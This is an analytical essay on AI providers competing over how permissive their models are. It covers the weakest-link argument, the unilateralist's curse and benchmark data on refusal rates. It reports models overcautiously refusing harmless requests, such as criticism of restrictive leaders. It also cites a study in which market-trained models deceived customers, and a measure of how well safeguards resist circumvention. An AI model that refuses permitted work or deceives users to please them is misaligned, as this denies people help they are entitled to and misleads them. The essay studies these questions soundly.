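# Competition on permissiveness among AI providers and the weakest-link problem

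## The argument and its two claims

Competition on permissiveness is competition among AI providers, the companies that offer models to the public or to other businesses, over how much their models will do. Each provider sets its own limits, and a person refused by one can try another. Critics see two dangers: that the least restrictive provider determines what everyone can get, and that more restrictive providers relax their rules to keep customers.

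Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, supply a concrete case. They wrote 15 requests for practical help towards a harmful biological end, with no medical or defensive purpose attached, and judged that any well-aligned model should decline them. They put each request five times to 19 models. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, refused all 75 times. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, refused once. So someone who took one of these requests to all three companies would have met two refusals and, almost certainly, one reply that did not refuse. (How useful that reply would have been is another matter: the test counted refusals and did not grade the help.)

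Many of a model's refusals are only defaults, meaning behavior that applies unless someone changes the settings. For example, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to treat any user whose age it could not confirm as under 18, and to let adults lift the restrictions by proving their age. The same model would then refuse a request for erotica from an unverified user but fulfill it for a verified adult.

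Permissiveness is how much a provider's model will do on request in a given category of behaviour. A company can be relaxed about violent fiction but strict about pathogens, for example. Permissiveness also comes in degrees. Weidener and colleagues graded responses on a scale from full compliance, through help with caveats and omissions, to deflection and outright refusal. On their riskiest research prompts, half of the 18 leading models often hedged but still helped, which a count of refusals would not show.

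### Why people want providers to differ

No company can avoid the problem by building a neutral model. Axios' *AI's new no-rules world* pointed out early in 2025 that no "values-free" AI is available, because every chatbot's answers display values that some user will object to. A market with several providers at least keeps one company from choosing those values for everyone.

Users who resent the present choices tend to complain about who makes them. In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann, a critic of the big companies' safety rules, objected to a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". Members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run AI models on their own computers, share this grievance. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of that forum, records the complaint that a model limited for safety is like "a dull knife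 that can't cut". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the erotica plan on similar grounds: "We are not the elected moral police of the world."

There is also an economic case. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that if one or a few models were used throughout the economy, their weaknesses would appear everywhere at once and economic power would be concentrated in a few hands. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters.

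Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, went further and proved a version of the case for variety. Their user has a decision to make and can consult models from several providers, each of which would like to steer that decision its own way. They give the example of a doctor whose diagnostic models come from rival drug companies. Every model favours good treatment, other things being equal, and every model also favours its maker's pills. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the world is in state y, and U₁ to U_k for the same quantity as each of the k providers sees it. The central assumption is that some weighted sum of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

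u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c

where no weight w is negative and c is a constant. In the doctor's case a simple average will do, because the biases towards rival pills cancel. Given this assumption, and a user who tries out the models and then settles on the best one, competition in equilibrium leaves the user about as well off as a single perfectly aligned model would. None of the actual models need be aligned with the user at all. The assumption also gets easier to satisfy as the providers become more varied.

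A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extended the result to many users who want different things. The result holds, under a similar condition, when providers can tailor their models to each user, but it can fail when a provider must give everyone the same model. For that second case, the paper constructs an equilibrium in which the models give users no useful information.

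Both papers measure success by the users' own utility, which leaves out people who never use the product. The weakest-link argument is about users who want to hurt somebody, and a market that serves each user's ends will serve them too.

### The two claims

The weakest-link claim is that the most permissive provider within reach sets the effective limit on what every user can obtain, meaning the strictest restriction a user cannot escape by changing provider. A user refused by one provider moves to another that complies. If nine companies refuse a request and a tenth does not, the nine refusals delay the user but achieve little else.

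The competitive-pressure claim concerns how companies behave. It is that providers loosen their restrictions because stricter providers lose users.

Either claim can be true while the other is false, though commentators often treat them as a single race to the bottom. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, ruled out offering erotica in October 2025: "That's just not a service we're going to provide." He added, as Fortune (2025) reported, "Other companies will build that." Elon Musk's company xAI was already heading that way. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from its own plan to offer erotica, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) included a prediction that smaller, "more entrepreneurial players" would pick up the business. The weakest-link claim is true here because Microsoft's refusal did not make erotica unavailable to anyone,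 but the competitive-pressure claim is false for Microsoft, which did not loosen its policy in response to more permissive rivals.

For the reverse case, suppose that two providers are competing for a bank's contract, and the pressure to win it leads each to relax its rules on security testing. But the bank's staff are allowed to use only the model the bank has bought, so an even looser provider elsewhere does not affect what they can do with AI.

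The two claims are also in tension. If every user can already get a given kind of help from the loosest provider, a strict provider that loosens its rules adds little to what anyone can obtain. Its loosening matters most where users stay with it because they are locked in or don't bother to look elsewhere, and there the weakest-link claim is false. Anyone who makes both claims without qualification about the same behaviour needs to explain how they are compatible. One possible explanation is that the strict provider has the better model, so its loosening improves the help available.

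### The premises

The weakest-link claim, taken as a reason for worry, needs four premises.

- Premise 1: Providers differ in what their models will do in the category in question.
- Premise 2: A refused user can reach the most permissive provider.
- Premise 3: The most permissive provider's model is capable enough for the task.
- Premise 4: Harm follows from availability, so that more people come to harm once the help is there to be had.

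The competitive-pressure claim needs three more.

- Premise 5: Refusals cost a provider users.
- Premise 6: Loosening wins those users back, or stops them from leaving.
- Premise 7: The gain exceeds the legal and reputational cost of loosening.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. On the 141 research prompts in the main part of *RefusalBench*, refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent for some models to about 95 percent for another.

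Reach and capability (premises 2 and 3) are harder to satisfy together. Open-weight models have almost complete reach, since anyone can download and run them, and some never refuse. But they are weaker than the best closed models. WNYC cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that they trail by less than a year, and forum members in *Open AI in the Wild* also lamented the gap. Whether the gap matters depends on the task. A model from last year can write a lewd story well, but it may be much worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the newest closed models have only recently become good at.

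The moral case depends mostly on premise 4, which discussions of the weakest link often skip. Much of what one provider refuses and another supplies injures nobody, or at most the adult who asked for it. This differs from bystander harm, which falls on someone other than the user. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of vehicles, where a safety failure can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who chose the car. Even for a dangerous request, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what is already available elsewhere. The most permissive provider adds little risk if a library supplies the same thing.

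Premises 5 to 7 are commercial, and all of them could fail. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, 15.3 percent named content filtering as a frustration, but people can complain about a product and keep using it. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that providers have the opposite incentive, because the best way to attract users is to make a chatbot less risky and improve its answers. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, but it fairly describes customers who fear embarrassment more than they resent refusals.

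### Who has made the argument

FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests how well models' safeguards hold up, states the weakest-link claim most plainly. The subtitle of its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, are noticed by security staff, or find a model that complies. Overall security therefore depends on "the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models", where "reachable" corresponds to premise 2 and "frontier" to premise 3. FAR.AI was describing people who set out to defeat safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to people who simply ask. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, raises the same worry from a careful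 company's perspective. Even if OpenAI dealt with every risk that its own systems pose, others might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* applied the idea to a government customer. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios concluded that if one company refuses, "another is likely to step in". The case is less clear-cut, since OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. The refusal also doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with consumers, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

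MacAskill and Davidson give the most careful statement of the competitive-pressure claim, partly because they present it as an objection to their own view. They write that competition might push companies towards maximally helpful models and "AIs without refusals in some contexts", such as military ones. They think the pressure is real but leaves companies considerable freedom. Companies with very different cultures succeed side by side. Users will not change provider over a behaviour that only mildly annoys them, and market pressure hardly affects conduct in rare events such as a constitutional crisis. The public has also not yet settled on what it expects of AI, and companies will build to meet whatever expectations emerge.

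El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They found that the models became more persuasive but also began to misdescribe products and invent facts. They concluded that market competition "risks turning into a race to the bottom". The experiment supports the competitive-pressure claim only by analogy, because its models deceived an audience to please it, whereas a permissive model does what its user openly asks.

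### A different race

People also use "race to the bottom" for the contest to build more capable models sooner, in which companies give up time, especially time for testing before release. In competition on permissiveness, they drop restrictions on models they already have. A company could do either without the other, by releasing its models late and letting them do almost anything, or by rushing them out under strict rules.

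Vipra and Korinek were describing the capability race when they warned of "dangerously competitive races where unsafe models are rapidly released". Other writers mix that race with competition on permissiveness. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, attacked the erotica plan in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. That plan concerns permissiveness, but his examples of an industry "known for cutting corners under pressure to compete" were mostly about speed and disclosure: a late safety framework at xAI, and test data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had apparently promised but not released before major launches. Axios likewise counted it as a loosened guardrail when Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. These are reasonable concerns, but they are not evidence that any company refused fewer requests in order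 to keep its users.

### When looser is better

Models also refuse requests that would harm nobody, and a provider that stops refusing them becomes more permissive and improves its product. Some of these refusals are hard to avoid because, as *AI safety is not a model property* explains, a model usually lacks the context to tell a bad use from a good one, such as whether a problem is somebody's homework. Others are harder to excuse. In July 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* reported a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

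Companies acknowledge that overcaution has a downside. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that the company takes the risk of overcaution as seriously as the risk of harm. The downside is easy to see in automated research, where a refusal at one step in a chain of programs stops the whole chain.

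*RefusalBench* distinguishes useful strictness from needless strictness. A third of its main prompts concern ordinary human proteins and another third concern dangerous agents such as toxins, with the task worded the same way. The score is the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones, so it is near 1 for a model that can tell them apart and near 0 for one that cannot. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95 percent of all prompts, so it must have refused most of the harmless ones. The best score, 0.787, went to xAI's Grok 4.20, which ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than its predecessors without refusing any more of the dangerous prompts. Weidener and colleagues also note that providers now openly compete to advertise fewer false refusals, and where those claims are accurate, competition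 on permissiveness benefits users.

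## When the most permissive provider sets the limit for everyone

The phrase "weakest link" comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys regardless of who paid for them. Economists used to assume that the amount of such a good is the sum of the members' contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule the group gets only the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it gets the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city. If safety depends on the total strength of a wall that everyone helps to build, the efforts add up. If the wall is uneven and attackers come over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

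Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. If gᵢ is the height of islander i's dike, everyone's protection is

G = min(g₁, …, gₙ)

and any height that one islander adds above the lowest dike does nothing.

AI providers are like the islanders, and their restrictions are like the dikes. One could equally call the market a best-shot case, since the least strict provider is also the most permissive, and a user who wants help needs only one willing provider. That is bad if the request is dangerous, but good if the other providers are refusing something harmless.

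An islander who skimps on a dike gets flooded too, which is why Hirshleifer expected people to shirk less under a weakest-link rule than under the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments. The comparison fails in this respect for AI providers, because the harm a provider permits usually falls on bystanders while the provider gains a customer. There is therefore much less reason to expect the most permissive provider to become stricter.

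The discouraging part of the theory applies better to AI providers. Varian shows that nobody gains by making more effort than the participant who cares least, and that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as participants with differing costs join it. So if a strict provider refuses some kind of help only to keep people from getting it, it has a reason to stop refusing once a rival supplies that help, even if it loses no users by refusing.

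Brooks objected to the island example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointing out that an islander who distrusts the neighbours can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side. This is wasteful (Brooks's two-person example needs five lengths of dike instead of four), but it works. Likewise, a bank can repair the flaws in its software no matter what any AI provider permits. The most permissive provider still determines what an attacker can get, but the attacker can do less harm with it.

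### The minimum and the average

Let sᵢ be the strictness of provider i in some category of behaviour, measured as the number of requests out of 100 that its model refuses. For a determined user, who will try every provider within reach, the effective limit is

L = min sᵢ, taken over the providers i in R

where R is the set of providers that this user can reach. Other users stay where they are and live with their own provider's rules. The strictness that they meet, on average, is

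A = m₁s₁ + … + m_N s_N

where mᵢ is provider i's share of users and N is the number of providers.

A and L can be far apart. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of global users, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 percent, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026). If we assume, for illustration, that these three refuse 95 requests in 100 and everyone else refuses 5, then A is about 81 and L is 5.

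If ChatGPT alone loosens, from 95 to 75, the average falls by 9 points and the minimum stays the same. If instead a new provider with a handful of users and no restrictions enters the market, the minimum drops to zero and the average hardly changes. A change at the largest provider therefore matters mainly for casual users, while a change at an obscure one matters mainly for determined users. The effect of a large provider on the average also depends on how usage is measured. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. With that weight, the same loosening would lower the average by more than 16 points.

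If anything, the formula for L overstates the restrictions users face, because it puts all providers on one scale. If one company refuses violent fiction but allows lewd jokes, and another does the reverse, a user with access to both can get the fiction and the jokes, and so faces fewer restrictions than someone who uses only one.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a reason to expect a permissive provider even if every provider means well. They consider a group of people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the step would do good overall, but each may misjudge it. If the step is in fact harmful, the person who takes it will be whoever overestimates its value most, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates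 it enough to act. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, remarking that a few "could do little harm".

In their model the step has a true value V\*, and each person's estimate of it is V\* plus a random error. A person acts if the estimate comes out above zero. When V\* is negative, the chance that a given person acts by mistake is

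p = 1 − F(−V\*)

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased and the average estimate is quite accurate, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead.

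For AI, p is the chance that a given provider permits some behaviour. If p is 0.1, each provider has a 90 percent chance of refusing. With ten providers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one permits it is about 65 percent.

When a request is harmless, having many providers helps the user. If each of the ten providers independently had an even chance of wrongly refusing a harmless request, all ten would refuse it about once in a thousand times. Bostrom and his co-authors make the same point about beneficial initiatives, where a few overcautious people do no damage because somebody else will go ahead.

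The curse is also milder when the step can be undone. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the rules next week, but once it has released the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

### Shared judgements and different values

The 65 percent figure assumes that the ten decisions are independent, which they surely are not. Providers hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and worry about the same lawsuits. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, and that allowing for it makes the model far more complex.

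A crude version is enough to show the direction. Suppose that with probability c all the providers adopt one common judgement, and otherwise each decides alone. Then c is also the correlation between any two providers' decisions, and the chance that at least one permits the behaviour becomes

P = c·p + (1 − c)·(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With p still at 0.1, this gives:

| Number of providers | Independent (c = 0) | Partly shared (c = 0.5) | Identical (c = 1) |
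|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Correlation therefore helps, but it also makes providers fail together. When their judgements are identical, every provider permits the behaviour in the 10 percent of cases that go wrong. Casual users then lose the protection that a majority of strict providers would at least have given them.

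Correlation can also be negative, and we should sometimes expect this in a market, because a company that sees its rivals refusing something may enter to offer it. If the ten providers took turns so that exactly one permitted the behaviour at any given time, each would still permit it only 10 percent of the time, but users could always get it.

Differences in values produce the same result even when no provider makes a mistake. All ten providers might know exactly what would follow from offering erotica to adults. Nine might think it is not worth it, while the tenth offers it because it puts more weight on adults' freedom to choose. Sharing evidence would not change the tenth provider's decision, because there is no error to correct. The formula still applies if p stands for the chance that a provider holds such values, but pooling information is no longer a remedy.

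It also becomes harder to call the result a curse. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that without a shared idea of the common good, the argument doesn't imply that people act alone more often than they should. The most permissive provider still sets the limit, but whether that limit is too low is a moral disagreement that the model can't settle. This matters a great deal for erotica, political satire or advice on drugs, but hardly at all for help with a biological weapon, because almost everyone agrees that such help is bad.

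### Relaxing the premises

All of this assumes that a user can use any provider without losing anything. Real users face obstacles, and each obstacle shrinks R, the set of providers a user can reach, more for some users than for others.

Search effort is the most obvious one, and for many people it is now small. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of US adults said they use AI chatbots (*About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The shares for individual products in Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116 percent of adults, so the average user has tried about 2.3 of them. The more engaged users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, recruited largely through Reddit, had used an average of 2.8 chatbots in the past six months, and only 17.6 percent had used just one.

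Switching rates can understate how easily a refused user can turn to another provider. In *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 percent of business teams changed provider in a year, but over roughly the same period the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 percent. A user refused by one model can try another without closing an account. Software can do this too. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, commonly use several at once.

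Some people stay with the provider they already use. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, avoided leaving Gemini for his hobbies because a new model would have to learn about him from scratch ("Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds"). That might well keep him from switching over a refused joke, but it would not stop someone with a serious purpose who doesn't need a chatbot that knows them. If one of ten providers is permissive, a person who tries three at random has a 30 percent chance of finding it, but people rarely search at random. Respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks* chose Grok for its content policy, so they evidently knew where to look. Search effort therefore weakens the weakest-link result by leaving casual users under their own provider's rules, but it does not remove it for determined users.

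Price also weakens the result without removing it. Subscription fees influenced which models the participants in *One Is Not Enough* used, and a permissive provider that charges will lose some users who are only curious. But anyone who values the help at more than the fee will pay it, and the fee for a chatbot is small compared with the other costs of a fraud or an attack. Price could remove the result for a group of users only if every permissive provider charged more than they could pay, and free models make that unlikely.

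Identity checks are different because they can shut out a whole class of people, such as children, however keen they are. Their effect depends on which provider runs them. If the strictest provider asks for proof of age, the limit for a 15-year-old does not change. If the most permissive one asks, the limit tightens to that of the most permissive provider that doesn't. The weakest-link result disappears for children only when every permissive provider within reach checks, and the checks work. Checks do little about adults who can pass them, except make them think twice about asking for something under their real name.

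Capability is the obstacle that can remove the result entirely. If a task needs a model of quality q, the minimum is taken only over reachable providers whose models are at least that good, so a permissive provider with a weaker model doesn't count. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected high training costs and the low cost of serving one more user to leave few companies at the frontier, with intense competition just behind it. The number of relevant providers therefore depends on the task. In the table above, going from ten capable providers to three cuts the chance of finding a permissive one from 65 to 27 percent, and if all three refuse, further searching won't help the user.

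This protection doesn't last, because a task that needs the best model this year may need only an average one later. It also never covered easy requests, such as writing a lewd story.

Users who try one provider after another also risk getting caught. Suppose each refused request carries a 5 percent risk that the provider's staff notice it and act. A user who meets nine refusals before reaching the tenth, permissive provider runs a cumulative risk of about 37 percent, which would deter many people. But someone who already knows which provider is permissive goes there first and avoids that risk. Detection is also a weaker deterrent if staff only close the account, because the user loses access to a company that was refusing anyway. Detection therefore reduces the permissive provider's effect on the overall limit, but mostly for users who don't know which provider is permissive. To remove that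 effect, the permissive provider would have to monitor for abuse too, or the strict ones would have to pass what they see to someone who can stop the user. No provider monitors a user who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

### Whether a provider should hold back alone

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to act, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

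One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning with the others before deciding. Another is to correct one's own estimate, as bidders can at an auction. The winner tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder asks what the prize is probably worth given that everyone else bid less. Likewise, a provider can ask how good an idea is likely to be given that all its rivals have turned it down. In the paper's example, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

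The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. The paper considers several rules for this, including a deliberately silly one that lets the tallest person choose, which does surprisingly well in the model. Its serious candidates are to defer to existing laws and customs, to hold a binding majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if one believes a majority would approve. The paper acknowledges that where no international law exists, deferring to national law leaves a gap, because the most permissive country then takes the place of the most permissive company.

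Voluntary restraint has a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February. Unlike AI providers, however, they had no paying customers to lose by waiting.

A commercial provider has some reason to behave like this. If nine competitors have declined to offer something, they may know about a lawsuit or a scandal that the tenth has not thought of. But this selfish version of the principle protects only the company. According to the 2013 paper, a self-interested agent can act against the common good either because it overestimates its own gain or because it really does gain at others' expense. Correcting the estimate fixes only the first problem.

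A provider also has the strongest commercial reason to ignore the principle when its restraint would matter most. Restraint changes what determined users can get only if every other capable provider within their reach also refuses. In that case, a provider that permitted the behaviour would have all the demand to itself. Once a rival has permitted it, holding back loses the provider less business but protects only its own casual users. A provider that sincerely cares about the public, or fears for its reputation, might follow the principle anyway, but the argument gives others little reason to.

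It is also not obvious that the public should always want them to. The 2013 paper concedes that the principle could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. Among AI companies, a habit of refusing whatever most rivals refuse would give a few firms a good deal of control over what people may ask. The 2016 paper adds that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people the action will affect, who may number in the millions.

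Another objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that many people in history who defied the majority were right, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that their principle might not have improved the past, but they suggest that other pressures to conform may once have been so strong that the curse usefully offset them. The objection is strong for AI where most providers are overcautious. If most models wrongly refuse to criticise restrictive leaders, a company that followed the majority would be wrong too. The essay itself makes an exception for areas like weapons technology, where the harms are widely understood.

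Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, draws a similar line. He argues that markets and institutions often catch one person's mistake before it does much damage, as when drug trials weed out a researcher's bad idea. The curse matters most where they don't, which he says happens with small chances of disaster, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He thought future AI would be all three. That seems right. He also says that large technology companies should take the most care, because governments will struggle to withdraw a product that is already popular, while smaller companies have less need to worry. This advice is sensible when the concern is casual users. It is backwards when the concern is determined users, because a small company with a capable model and few rules can set the limit for all of them, and if it has released the model's weights, regulators can't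 withdraw the model later.

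## How far apart providers' limits are today

Premise 1 is that providers differ in what their models will do. Several groups of researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026 by sending the same requests to each company's model and counting the refusals. Most used plain requests of the sort an ordinary user might type. The groups found large differences, though a company that is strict about one subject is often relaxed about another.

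### Political speech

The most detailed comparison is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta should allow on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests were for criticism of the authorities (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two were for material justifying or satirising violence against the authorities. The targets came from five countries that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers used four targets in each place and made each request five times, which produced 13,524 answers.

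The models refused 34 percent of the flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. The differences between individual models were much larger. Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent for the restrictive countries and 16 percent for the permissive ones. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both cases. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where the speech is legal. In five attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never produced a flyer for a protest against the Saudi crown prince, while Grok produced one every time.

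Users who are refused may not realise they have an alternative. When refusing, Claude sometimes cited a general rule against protest material about any political leader, yet the same model produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. A user who believes this explanation might assume that all chatbots follow the same rule.

The companies differed less on violence. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek refused more than 97 percent of these requests, but Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast complied with more than a quarter of them.

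These figures describe the models as software developers use them. The researchers turned off the hosting platforms' extra content filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the companies' own apps may be stricter.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested models on a wider range of lawful but controversial opinions. In August and September 2025 they sent 64 requests to each of eight models, on subjects such as slavery reparations, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. xAI's Grok 4 accepted all 64. Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 accepted 95 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 91 percent, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 80 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 73 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3 53 percent.

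The gap among the Western companies is less serious than it looks. Of the 64 requests, 24 asked for the arguments in favour of a position, and all six Western models answered every one. They differed only on the other 40, which asked for a Facebook post promoting the position. If Claude refused to write a post, the user could therefore still have got the arguments from Claude and written the post without help. The two Chinese models, however, also refused some requests for arguments, on subjects sensitive in China such as the Tiananmen massacre.

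With 64 requests, each sent once, a difference of a few points between two companies could be due to chance. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech, has collected 569,000 answers from 269 models. Its 2026 update ranked Mistral as the most permissive company, just ahead of xAI. Anthropic came 20th with a score of 39.3, where 100 would mean full compliance. An AI model judges the answers. When the project switched from an OpenAI judge to an xAI one, Anthropic's score fell by 3.6 points but its rank fell by only one place, so the order of the companies is more reliable than the exact scores.

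A company's products can also differ from each other in ways that a single company-wide score doesn't show. xAI's Grok 4.20 complied with 98.2 percent of SpeechMap's requests when it reasoned before answering and 62.6 percent when it didn't. A user refused by one version might therefore be able to get an answer from the other without leaving xAI.

### Hateful and dangerous requests

*The Safety Divide*, from the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models on ten requests that most people would want refused. Each model received each request ten times. The subjects included Holocaust denial, antisemitic conspiracy theories and illegal weapons. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the best score, 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 the worst, 57. Phi-4 refused 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, included for comparison.

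These scores are weak evidence for ranking the companies. ADL detected harmful answers partly by searching for words such as "racist" and "discriminate", so an answer condemning racism could lose points, although people also reviewed the results. ADL calls the study exploratory. The study does show that open-weight models can be strict by default. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results.

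Two other studies measured how well safeguards hold against people trying to get past them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that the strongest safeguards it tested, on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were more than a hundred times as strong as the weakest, on Grok 4.5. It also proposes a minimum standard for all frontier models. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) obtained harmful content in 2 percent of runs on Anthropic's system for developers and 67 percent of runs on Google's Gemini app for consumers.

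### Whether models are becoming more permissive

Most of the evidence suggests that limits on political and social subjects have loosened. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had run a smaller version of their test in February 2024. Between then and late 2025, acceptance rose from 36 to 73 percent for Anthropic, from 46 to 91 percent for Google and from 71 to 80 percent for OpenAI. The second test used more requests, so the increases are approximate, but a change in the questions seems unlikely to explain a doubling. Meta also reported that its models' refusal rate on debated political and social topics fell from 7 percent with Llama 3.3 to under 2 percent with Llama 4.

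A second study, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), tracked the same OpenAI and DeepSeek models from week to week by asking them to copy out 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. The pages are factual and public, so a refusal suggests unusual caution about the topic. Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for its successor GPT-5.

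The paper treats this drop in refusals as confirmation that GPT-5 refuses less, as OpenAI had announced. However, about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are nearly equal, at about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page on the persecution of the Uyghurs but copied hundreds of longer pages. Still, the drop shows at most a small loosening on sensitive subjects.

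A provider can also become stricter from one week to the next without notice or a new model. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20 percent of them. OpenAI announced neither change. Each topic covers only about ten pages, so each jump amounts to a handful of refusals, but the researchers checked one refusal by sending GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused outright 88 times and evaded the request the other 12.

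A provider can loosen its limits just as quickly. When Grok 4 Fast scored about 78 percent for compliance on SpeechMap, well below xAI's usual level, xAI rewrote the instructions the model receives before each conversation and asked SpeechMap to retest it. SpeechMap reported that compliance rose to between 94 and 98 percent.

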